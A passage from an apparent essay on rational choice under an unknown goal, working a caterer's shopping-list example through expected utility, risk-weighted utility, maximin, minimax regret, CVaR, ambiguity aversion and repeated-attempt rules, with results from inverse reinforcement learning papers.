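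The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* objects that people make many decisions only a few times, such as which career to pursue or whom to marry. The law of large numbers partly answers this objection, because it has versions for sequences of different choices, provided that the choices are independent and no small group of them accounts for most of the variation. Someone who maximises expected reward in thousands of varied small decisions will therefore probably do well overall. But if she has more at stake in one irreversible choice than in all her others combined, the others cannot make up for a bad result.

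Independence is a bigger problem when the unknown is a goal. If the caterer fills 100 orders from one client for the same undisclosed event, list B will earn an average of 8, 6 or 0 per order, rather than the expected 5.8. The goal was drawn only once, so repeating the purchase doesn't average over it. Many of the agents in earlier sections face the same problem, including an assistant that works for one person throughout.

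The argument also assumes that rewards add up across clients. According to the encyclopedia's entry, winning $10 million over ten games of roulette is not worth ten times as much as winning $1 million in one. Even with independent clients and additive rewards, the law of large numbers only makes a good average very likely, so an unlucky run of parties could still ruin a caterer who always buys list B.

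### Consistent preferences in a single choice

The coherence argument applies even to a decision made only once. It assumes only that the caterer's preferences between gambles, which the literature calls lotteries, are consistent with one another. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four conditions, or axioms, for such preferences.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
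- **Transitivity:** if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity:** if M ranks between L and N, some random mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a chance p of L to the same chance of M, when she would otherwise get the same N.

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof, which works as follows for the caterer. Her best outcome is list A at a dinner and her worst is list A at a party. By continuity, every other outcome is as good to her as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. Suppose this probability is 80% for list B at a dinner, 60% for list B at a reception and 0% for list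 B at a party.

By independence, she can replace each outcome in a gamble with its equivalent. Buying list B is then as good as a 0.58 chance of the best outcome (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0). If her other answers also match the table, the chances for lists A, C and D are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.40. All four lists are now gambles between the same two outcomes, so she should buy the one with the highest chance of the better outcome. These chances are the expected rewards divided by 10.

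Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, so their theorem can't justify the caterer's prior. Savage derived probabilities and utilities together. In his theory, the caterer considers a dinner more likely than a party if she would rather win a prize if the event is a dinner than win the same prize if it is a party. This works only if the prize is worth the same to her in both cases. The encyclopedia illustrates the requirement with someone buying either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet for an outing. The suit is worth more at the beach than on the courts, so the outcome has to be "a bathing suit at the beach", not "a bathing suit".

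But Savage also assumed that, for every outcome, some act produces it in every state. For the caterer, these acts would include one that results in "a children's party supplied from list C" even when the client is holding a dinner. Critics consider such acts implausible in general, and the acts are contradictory when the states are goals and the outcomes mention those goals.

Two approaches avoid this problem. Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries, described earlier, let her compare pairs of an event and a list without needing an act that produces the same pair in every state. Richard Jeffrey's theory, which uses a theorem by Ethan Bolker, assigns both probability and utility to propositions and doesn't use Savage's acts. But under Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences may fit two sets of probabilities that disagree about which of two events is more likely.

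Completeness is also a strong requirement when the goal is unknown, because the caterer has to compare every result at a dinner with every result at a party. If she has no common scale for them, the theorem doesn't apply to her.

### Rewards that are not utilities

The numbers in these theorems measure how much outcomes matter to the agent when it chooses between gambles. A reward may measure something else, such as profit or a client's rating. Suppose the rewards in the caterer's table are profits and her utility is the square root of the reward, so each extra unit of profit matters less to her than the one before.

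| Shopping list | Expected reward | Expected square root of reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 1.88 |
| B | 5.8 | 2.15 |
| C | 5.2 | 2.24 |
| D | 4.0 | 2.00 |

She should now buy list C, because it never earns very little. List D also becomes admissible. At a party, it has a utility of 2, while a coin toss between lists B and C has an expected utility of only 1.5. List D would even be the best choice for someone who assigned a probability of 0.8 to a reception and 0.2 to a party.

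The theorems therefore support maximising expected reward only if the rewards are already utilities that reflect the agent's attitude to risk. The caterer can check this with Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries. Suppose she thinks list C at a party is as good as a 95% chance of list A at a dinner and a 5% chance of list A at a party. The table implies 90% instead of 95%, so the square roots of the rewards fit her preferences better, and she should convert the rewards before averaging. When she makes several choices in a row, she should convert the plan's total reward, for the same reason that the agent collecting coins had to take the logarithm of its final number.

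### Allais preferences and Buchak's objection

Some people's attitudes to risk don't fit any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices, which are easiest to compare as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky alternative | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
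| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer the sure million to the risky alternative, but prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. Within each pair, the gambles differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and in the same way. Let u(x) be the utility of x million dollars. Preferring the sure million requires 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), and preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the reverse, so someone with both preferences violates independence.

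A review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses to preferences that violate expected utility theory: reject the theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. For example, winning nothing might be worse for someone who could have had a sure million, because she would regret her choice. This follows the principle in *Modelling Rational Agents* that outcomes must include everything that matters to the agent. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any preferences will satisfy the axioms, and the theory will rule nothing out.

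The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), uses two coffee drinkers to explain why Buchak rejects that theory. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys every cup equally but cares a great deal about a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of none or two. Expected utility theory can explain these preferences only if a second cup is worth less than the first to both drinkers, which is false of the second drinker.

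The entry also describes a theorem by Matthew Rabin. If someone who maximises expected utility would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. So a utility function that explains caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about large ones.

In Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent starts with the worst possible utility, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement:

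u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), where the utilities run from worst to best and pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it is the expected value of the lower of two independent draws from the gamble, and if r(p) = p³, the lowest of three. Suppose r(p) = p² and the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The agent then prefers the sure million to the risky alternative (1 against 0.99), but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million (0.020 against 0.012), which is the pattern Allais described.

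For the caterer, with the rewards in her table as utilities, the rule gives the following values.

| Shopping list | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 2.89 | 1.64 |
| B | 5.8 | 4.34 | 3.32 |
| C | 5.2 | 4.14 | 3.72 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A mildly cautious caterer still buys list B, but a very cautious one buys list D, which doesn't maximise expected reward under any prior. The domination argument doesn't persuade her, because she doesn't value a coin toss at its average. With r(p) = p³, an even chance of 0 or 9 at a party is worth only about 1.1 to her, much less than a certain 4.

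One common objection is that such an agent may not carry out its own plans. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² will receive $1 million if she draws one of tickets 12 to 100. If she draws one of the other 11, she can choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which has twice the utility for her. Before the draw, she prefers to plan on taking the million, which guarantees it whatever she draws. Once she draws one of the 11 tickets, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65 and the million only 1, so she gambles. If she foresees this, she would give up a little money in advance to have the choice removed. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem, because under independence the tickets it didn't draw don't affect its later preference.

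Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different problem, which is that anyone facing a gamble also faces uncertainty in the rest of her life. Suppose the caterer's other earnings are independent of this event and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If she applies r(p) = p³ to her total earnings, list B is the best choice again, about 0.4 ahead of list C. Her other earnings vary so much that her choice of list has little effect on whether her total is among her worst. An agent with enough background risk will therefore choose much as if it maximised expected reward, even if it accepts Buchak's theory. Thoma and Weisberg argue that background risk also removes the Allais preferences that the theory was meant to allow. Buchak responds in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

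According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary. On her view, a caterer who buys list B because it has the highest expected utility is therefore rational, but another caterer with the same probabilities and utilities could rationally choose a different list.

### Possible goals in the place of people

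The economist John Harsanyi used the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to argue that a society should rank policies by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem also applies to an agent with several possible goals if each reward function takes the place of a person. Hänni's version has three premises.

1. The ranking of lotteries under each goal satisfies the four axioms.
2. The agent's overall ranking satisfies them too.
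3. If two lotteries are equally good under every goal, the agent is indifferent between them. (This is a *Pareto* condition.)

It follows that the agent's overall utility for an act is a constant plus Σ c(θ) R(a, θ), where the weights c(θ) are fixed numbers. Otherwise, the overall utility would have a part that no combination of the reward functions could produce, and some shift in the probabilities of the outcomes would change the overall utility without changing the expected reward under any goal. That would violate the Pareto condition.

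The Pareto condition excludes nothing in the caterer's case, because no two different lotteries over her four lists are equally good at all three events. She could put list D first and still satisfy all three premises, though at least one event would then have a negative weight. Hänni shows that a stronger condition rules out negative weights. Under this condition, if one lottery is at least as good as another under every goal, the agent must rank it at least as high. If she must also prefer a lottery that is better under every goal, she cannot put list D first, because the coin toss between lists B and C is better at every event.

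The weights in the theorem also depend on the units of the rewards, so the theorem doesn't show that they are probabilities. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, in a passage that *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes. Someone judging a society impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being any person in it, and the value of that prospect is the average of everyone's utilities. The caterer actually faces a 0.5 chance of a dinner, so if she accepts expected utility, her weights should be her own probabilities, which need not be equal.

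Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, considers an agent who is unsure which theory of value is true, and derives a unique probability for each theory and a common scale for all of them from how the agent ranks prospects. He applies Karni and Schmeidler's theorem with theories of value in place of states, and adds a Pareto condition. This requires the agent to rank some strange prospects, such as pressing a demon's button that makes an animal suffer only if a particular theory is true.

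Riedener also uses the axioms to argue against following only the most probable theory and letting the others break ties. Suppose two plans are equally good for a dinner, the most likely event, but one is better for a party. A caterer who follows this rule prefers that plan. But she would reject it if it also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly worse dinner, however much better it was for a party. The rule therefore violates the continuity axiom.

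Harsanyi's premises are in one respect easier to accept for goals than for people. A parent with one indivisible treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to one of them, because the coin gives both a fair chance. A weighted sum of the children's utilities can't express this preference if the parent is indifferent about which child gets the treat. Fairness of this kind doesn't arise between possible goals. If the client turns out to be holding a dinner, the caterer hasn't been unfair to anyone by giving the party too little weight.

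In other respects, the premises are harder to accept for goals. Hänni doubts whether a duty-based moral theory corresponds to a ranking of possible world histories that satisfies the axioms, and Riedener restricts his theorem to theories that satisfy them. The premise about the agent's overall ranking includes independence, so a caterer who agrees with Buchak would reject it too.

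## When worst-case, tail and repeated-attempt criteria choose differently

A caterer who rejects the arguments for averaging can judge each list by its worst result instead. Under *maximin*, she picks the list whose smallest reward is largest. Under *minimax regret*, she picks the list whose largest regret is smallest. Neither rule uses her probabilities for the events.

| Shopping list | Smallest reward | Largest regret | Expected reward |
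|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 5.3 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 5.8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5.2 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |

Each criterion picks a different list: maximin picks D, minimax regret picks C, and expected reward picks B.

### Maximin

Maximin makes most sense when someone is trying to make the agent's choice turn out badly. Suppose a rival can talk the client into any of the three events, and the rival picks the event after seeing what the caterer has bought. If she buys list A or B, he picks a children's party and she earns 0. If she buys list C, he picks a reception and she earns 3. List D earns 4 whatever he does, so she should buy it. Someone who maximises expected reward would also buy list D, because the probability of each event now depends on the purchase.

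If the rival must act before he sees her purchase, she can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose between lists B and C. Her average reward is then 6.5 at a dinner and 4.5 at a reception or a party. She can't guarantee an average above 4.5, because no list averages more than that against a rival who arranges a reception three-quarters of the time and a party otherwise. The coin toss dominates list D, so D is the maximin choice only if she can't randomise or the rival sees how the coin lands.

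With an ordinary client, who isn't trying to hurt the caterer, maximin can sacrifice a lot of expected reward. If the probability of a party fell to 0.001, with dinners and receptions still in a 5 to 3 ratio, list B would have an expected reward of 7.24. A maximin caterer would still buy list D and get a reward of 4.

A caterer using maximin has to decide how much each list improves each event, and also whether a badly catered party is worse than a badly catered reception. Expected reward doesn't require the second comparison. Adding 5 to every party reward doesn't change which list has the highest expected reward, but it raises list B's worst result from 0 to 5, so maximin switches from list D to list B.

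She might have a better reason to buy list D. Suppose she goes out of business if she earns less than 4. She is certain to survive with list D, but her probability of survival is 0.5 with list A, 0.8 with B and 0.7 with C. She doesn't need maximin to justify choosing list D, since maximising the probability of survival is a case of maximising expected utility. If list D sells out, she should buy list B, which gives her the best remaining chance of survival, whereas under maximin she would buy list C.

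### Minimax regret and the least favourable prior

Adding a constant to all the rewards for one event doesn't change any regrets, so minimax regret avoids the problem of comparing levels. Without randomising, the caterer can keep her regret to 5 by buying list C. She can lower this limit by choosing lists A, B and C at random with probabilities 24/84, 7/84 and 53/84, or about 29%, 8% and 63%. Her expected regret is then:

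- (24 × 0 + 7 × 2 + 53 × 5)/84 = 279/84 at a dinner
- (24 × 5 + 7 × 0 + 53 × 3)/84 = 279/84 at a reception
- (24 × 9 + 7 × 9 + 53 × 0)/84 = 279/84 at a party

This is 93/28, or about 3.32, at every event. To see that she can't do better, suppose the prior is 15/28 for a dinner, 6/28 for a reception and 7/28 for a party. Lists A, B and C then each have an expected regret of 93/28, and list D has 137/28, so every random choice among them has an expected regret of at least 93/28. A choice with a regret below 93/28 at all three events would have an expected regret below 93/28, so no such choice exists.

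Statisticians call this the *least favourable prior*, because it makes the lowest attainable expected loss as high as possible. Van Rooyen states the general result. If the sets of goals, acts and observations are finite and the agent can randomise, then for any loss

lowest worst-case risk = largest minimum Bayes risk over all priors.

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because the largest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem. When the loss is regret, the minimum Bayes risk without evidence is the value of perfect information. So learning the event before she shops can't be worth more than 3.32 to her, whatever her prior over these three events, and it is worth 2.8 under her actual prior.

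Minimax regret differs from minimising *expected* regret, which always agrees with maximising expected reward. The random choice above minimises expected regret under the least favourable prior. Under the caterer's own probabilities, its expected regret is 3.32 and list B's is 2.8, so choosing at random would raise her expected regret by 0.52 in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on those probabilities.

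The guarantee is more useful to someone who has to set one rule for many unknown situations. Suppose a company runs caterers in fifty towns and doesn't know how common each event is in any of them. If they all randomise with these probabilities, the average regret will be about 3.32 in every town. If they all buy list B, the average regret will be at most 2 in a town with no parties but 9 in a town where every event is a party.

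The figure of 3.32 is an average over the random draw. Once the draw has selected list A, a caterer's regret could be as high as 9. If she distrusts averages even when she knows the probabilities, she should buy list C, which limits her actual regret to 5.

Minimax regret can also depend on lists that the caterer would never buy. Adding the earlier extra list, worth 10 at a reception and 0 at the other events, to the menu raises every other list's regret at a reception by 4. The largest regrets of lists A to D become 9, 9, 7 and 6, so she switches from list C to list D. The extra list has a largest regret of 10, so she doesn't buy it.

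### Averaging over the worst cases

An agent can be cautious without considering only the worst case. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean reward over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. When the fraction is 100%, CVaR is the expected reward, and as the fraction approaches zero, it becomes the smallest reward with positive probability.

For example, the worst 60% of cases for list B consist of all the parties (20%), all the receptions (30%) and a fifth of the dinners (10%). The CVaR at 60% is therefore (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 8)/0.6 = 4.33.

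| Shopping list | Worst 10% | Worst 30% | Worst 50% | Worst 60% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 2.17 | 5.3 |
| B | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.33 | 5.8 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

List D is the best choice when the fraction α is below 55%, and list B is best from then on. The switch happens where list B's CVaR, which is 8 − 2.2/α for α of at least 0.5, equals list D's CVaR of 4. So a caterer prefers list D only if she ignores more than the best 45% of possible results.

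CVaR is a special case of Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Its weight r(p) is 0 up to p = 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. An agent that uses CVaR can therefore fail to carry out its own plans, as other risk-weighted agents can.

Regret and reward no longer lead to the same choice when the agent looks only at the tail. Over the worst 10% of cases, the average regret is 9 for lists A and B, 6 for list D and 5 for list C. A caterer who worries about the worst regrets should buy list C, while one who worries about the worst rewards should buy list D. The best available reward cancelled out of the earlier comparison because every list was averaged over the same events with the same weights, but it doesn't cancel here because each list has its own worst cases.

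The result also depends on how she treats a coin toss. If she first averages over the coin for each event, a toss between lists B and C is worth 6.5, 4.5 and 4.5, so it beats list D at every level. If she counts each outcome separately, 10% of the cases are parties for which she bought list B because of the toss, and the average over the worst 10% is 0. Most work on policies takes the first approach, since the value of a policy under one reward function is an average over chance.

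### Tail criteria for policies learned from demonstrations

Researchers have applied tail criteria to agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has watched experts lift patients out of bed. Before using the robot's policy, the hospital would want to know how much worse that policy might be than the best policy under the experts' unknown reward function. If the possible gap is too large, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

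The answer depends on how the rewards are scaled, just as the caterer's choice did. Brown and Niekum assume that each state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

An absolute worst-case bound can be too pessimistic because the worst reward function puts all its weight on the one feature where the robot's behaviour differs most from the expert's. For instance, if a delivery robot walks on grass more often than the expert did, the bound may come from a reward function that depends only on grass, however unlikely the demonstrations make that reward function.

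Brown and Niekum instead draw reward functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's regret under each one, and find the level that the regret stays below with, say, 95% probability. This level is the *value at risk*. To allow for sampling error, they report a slightly higher value than the sample quantile. With 1,000 independent samples, a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile is the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. Their samples come from a random walk, so they aren't fully independent and the true confidence may be lower. In tests on grid navigation and simulated driving, their bound was tighter and more accurate than one based on feature counts.

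Unlike CVaR, value at risk does not depend on how bad the cases beyond the quantile are. List B's regret is 2 or less with probability 0.8, so its value at risk at the 80% level is 2. It would still be 2 if the regret at a party were 900 instead of 9.

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use the same measure to choose what the robot asks. The robot requests a demonstration in the state where its current policy has the highest value at risk, and stops asking when this falls below a set threshold in every state. In one example, a robot has seen somebody put a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table, or near a particular cup, and these goals call for different actions only when the table is arranged differently.

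A robot that asks wherever it is most unsure what to do can waste questions. In one grid world, every route from certain states crossed the same coloured square, so the expert's opinion of that colour couldn't change the best route. The uncertainty-based method still asked about such a state, while the value-at-risk method asked about another colour. In a different test, where people marked the good and bad parts of a route, the value-at-risk method learned less per question than a method that maximised information. But it chose each question in 0.01 seconds, while the information-maximising method took 866 seconds.

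These studies use the tail to evaluate policies or choose questions. A more direct test is to choose the policy itself by its tail. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a new method, QVIRL. It fits an approximate distribution to the value of taking each action and acting optimally afterwards, then calculates rewards by subtracting the expected value of the next state from the value of the action. This is much faster than calculating values from rewards, because it avoids solving for the best policy again for each reward function considered.

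The researchers generated 100 random grids of 64 squares and gave the learner five expert demonstrations of five steps each. For each method, one policy maximised the average return over that method's posterior, and another maximised the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions. They evaluated all the policies with ValueWalk, a slower sampling method that served as a reference for the true posterior. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best policy for the true reward function, but scores can exceed 100 under other reward functions.

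| Method | What the policy maximises | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, an earlier approximation | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, an earlier approximation | Worst 10% | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

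With QVIRL, the cautious policy lost 16.8 points on average, and its gain in the tail was only 0.7 points, far less than the standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than its mean. Tail criteria have this difficulty in general because they depend most on unlikely reward functions, about which an approximation has the least information. Even with ValueWalk, the tail gain was 2.2 points, also within the standard errors.

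They write that the cautious policies had lower average returns for all the methods, but in their figures AVRIL's cautious policy did better on all three measures, including average return. AVRIL's posterior was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward in only 52% of states. Caution may have partly made up for this, though AVRIL still did much worse than the other two methods.

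The best policy for the true reward function scored only 64 on the posterior average and −4 in the tail. It passed through states that the demonstrations gave little information about, where the learner had to allow for negative rewards. A policy can therefore look dangerous simply because the learner doesn't yet know the goal.

### When the agent doesn't trust any single prior

Tail criteria still need a prior, because the prior determines which cases make up the worst 10%. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between *risk*, where the agent knows the probabilities, and *ambiguity*, where it doesn't.

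Daniel Ellsberg argued that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Suppose one box holds 50 red and 50 green marbles, and another holds 100 red and green marbles in unknown proportions. Someone who will win a prize if she draws green prefers to draw from the first box. If she has a single prior, she must think green is less likely than red in the second box, so she should prefer that box when the prize is for red. Many people choose the first box both times, which no single prior can explain.

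An agent can represent ambiguity with a set of priors and value each act by its expected reward under the worst one:

value of a = min Σ p(θ) R(a, θ), where the minimum is over the priors p in the set.

If the person above thinks the second box could be anywhere from 40% to 60% green, under this rule she values it at a 40% chance of the prize for either colour, so she prefers the known box both times. The rule is the same as ordinary expected reward when the set contains only one prior, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible prior.

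Suppose the caterer thinks the probability q of a party is between 0.1 and 0.4, and splits the remaining probability between dinners and receptions in a 5 to 3 ratio. List B has an expected reward of 7.25(1 − q), which falls to 4.35 at q = 0.4. List C has an expected reward of 4.25 + 4.75q, which falls to 4.73 at q = 0.1. The lowest values for lists A and D are 3.98 and 4. List C has the highest minimum, so she should buy it. If she instead gave every value of q in the range equal weight, her probability for a party would be 0.25, and lists B and C would tie.

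A coin toss between lists B and C has a lowest expected reward of 5.25 over the range, which is higher than that of either list alone. List B does worst when parties are common and list C when they are rare, so tossing a coin makes expected reward depend less on the unknown probability. With a single prior, the toss can't have a higher expected reward than the better of the two lists.

To use this rule, the caterer has to choose the limits of the range. If she lowers the upper limit from 0.4 to below about 0.35, list B becomes the best single list again. She may have adopted a range because she didn't trust the figure of 0.2, but her choice of list now depends on whether she sets the upper limit above or below about 0.35, and she probably has no better evidence for that.

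Evidence can make the ambiguity unimportant. If the client asks about high chairs, as in the earlier example, the range moves to 0.5–0.86, which is slightly wider than before, but every prior in it now favours list C. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that with enough shared evidence the priors also become similar, and the rule becomes ordinary Bayesian choice.

They also describe an agent that falls back on a default, such as stopping, when the priors differ too much. In their experiments, agents had access to several models whose predictions tended to differ in unfamiliar situations. The agents learned how to respond to these differences, so their attitude to ambiguity depended on which responses had worked in training.

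### Trying again until something works

Agents that can keep trying pose another challenge to expected reward. Suppose the client will accept only the best list for her event and refuses the others without explanation. The caterer makes one offer a day until the client accepts. If the caterer offers list A every day, half her clients will never accept, so the expected number of offers is infinite.

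Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, study an agent that picks at random with the same probabilities on every try. If it picks the right act for goal θ with probability π(θ), it needs 1/π(θ) tries on average. Over the prior, the expected number of tries is

Σ p(θ)/π(θ).

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one act to another must not change the expected number of attempts, so p(θ)/π(θ)² must be the same for every goal. The agent should therefore choose each act in proportion to the square root of its goal's probability. The caterer should offer lists A, B and C with probabilities of about 42%, 32% and 26%, and she then needs (√0.5 + √0.3 + √0.2)² ≈ 2.9 offers on average.

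Eysenbach and Levine use this result to explain the success of maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning, which trains agents to vary their actions as well as to earn reward. They argue that maximising expected utility can't produce this kind of exploration, but the square-root rule does minimise a Bayes risk, because the expected number of tries is an expected loss averaged over the prior. The rule is random only because the agent has to use the same probabilities on every try.

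A caterer who remembers which lists the client has refused can offer A, then B, then C, without needing to randomise. She needs 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 offers on average. Eysenbach and Levine's own example of a physician is closer to this case, since the physician prescribes a different drug when the first one fails.

The best rule also depends on whether the goal stays the same between attempts. The next table compares the expected number of offers needed when all go to one client and when each goes to a new client.

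| Rule | Same client each time | New client each time |
|---|---|---|
| Always offer list A | infinite | 2.0 |
| Offer each list a third of the time | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Match the probabilities (50%, 30%, 20%) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Use square roots (42%, 32%, 26%) | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Best rule with memory | 1.7 | 2.0 |

If the client is new each time, past refusals are irrelevant and the caterer should always offer list A. The square-root rule helps only an agent that faces the same goal repeatedly and can't remember or record its failures. A group of identical robots that search separately and can't communicate might fit this description.

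Eysenbach and Levine also suggest that the result may help explain *probability matching*, in which people and many animals choose each option about as often as it is correct. In one comparison they cite, Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats almost always chose the likelier option. But exact matching takes three tries on average for three goals, the same as choosing with equal probabilities. If one of two options is right 70% of the time, people who match exactly will choose it 70% of the time, while the square-root rule predicts 60%, so an experiment could distinguish between them.

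### Goals chosen by an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine prove a second result, in which an adversary chooses the reward function. In their example, one action is worth 2 and another is worth 1. The adversary picks a probability q and adds −ln q to the first reward and −ln(1 − q) to the second. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary sets q = 1 and the agent gets 2. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action about 73% of the time and gets at least 2.31 on average, whatever q the adversary picks.

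The result is a form of maximin over a particular set of reward functions. The additions are never negative, so this adversary can't lower either reward below its original value. The guarantee doesn't cover other changes to the rewards, such as a large penalty on one action.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies how an agent should practise before an adversary gives it a goal. Some algorithms teach the agent *skills*, which are policies that lead to recognisably different states, by maximising the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. Mutual information measures how much an observer could learn about the skill from those states. When the goal arrives, the agent adapts and incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new pattern of visits and its old one. Eysenbach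 et al. prove that the average pattern of visits over all the learned skills is the starting point with the lowest worst-case sum of regret and adaptation penalty.

For example, suppose a robot can divide its time freely between three rooms, and its goal will require it to spend all its time in one of them. If it starts by giving a room a share s of its time, adapting to that room carries a penalty of −ln s. Equal shares give a penalty of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 whichever room the goal requires. If the robot knows that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, using those as its shares lowers the average penalty to 1.03 but raises the penalty for the least likely room to 1.61. The same duality applies as with minimax regret, so 1.10 is also the highest average penalty under any prior when the robot knows the prior and chooses the best shares for it. The equal prior gives this maximum.

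The adversary in the theorem can make rewards as large as it likes, so the agent has to adapt completely and the result depends only on the penalty for adapting. The theorem also assumes the agent can adapt exactly without collecting data. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the skills don't include the best policy for every reward function, however many the agent learns. Beyond a certain number, new skills duplicate earlier ones.

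An adversary can do more damage if it chooses goals after seeing the agent's data. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study an agent that learns its goal before each episode but doesn't know the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states, all equally likely, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If a goal fixed in advance rewards 50 of those states with 1 and the rest with 0, the agent will estimate the action's value as 0.5, with a standard error of 0.005. But an adversary who has seen the data can reward only the states that came up more often than average. The agent will then estimate about 0.54, while the true value is still close to 0.5. Russo and Zou describe a data analyst who makes a similar error when she reports the most striking of many results.

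Kandemir and Çelikok work out how fast regret grows on a family of hard problems with S states and K episodes, where the adversary also chooses the starting states. Here, regret is the reward lost by not knowing the transition probabilities. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Goals and agent | Growth of regret | Multiple of the first row for 256 states |
|---|---|---|
| Goals fixed in advance | √(SK) | 1 |
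| Adversary sees the data; best possible agent | S^(3/4) √K | 4 |
| Adversary sees the data; agent doesn't learn from past goals | S √K | 16 |

The comparison assumes at least S³ episodes (about 17 million for 256 states), so it describes a very experienced agent.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, has agents seek information as well as reward. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the expected information from trying an action again shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n tries, while the error in its estimated value shrinks only as 1/√n. An agent that explores in proportion to the information can therefore stop trying the best action too early. Exploring in proportion to the square root of the information fixes this. For a fixed goal, the corrected agent has no better guarantee than one that tracks the uncertainty in the value of its current goal. But when an adversary chooses goals based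 on the agent's data, the second agent can fail almost completely, whereas a version of the corrected agent achieves the rate in the last row because its margin for error covers every goal at once.

The best possible agent does even better by treating past goals as evidence, because an adversary who knows the true transition probabilities reveals something about them with each goal it chooses. In the example with 100 states, an agent that knew the adversary always placed reward in the over-represented states could subtract the expected excess of 0.04 from its estimate. The transition probabilities are harder to infer from the goals chosen by the adversary in the theorem, so even an agent that knows this adversary's strategy has more regret than it would with goals fixed in advance.
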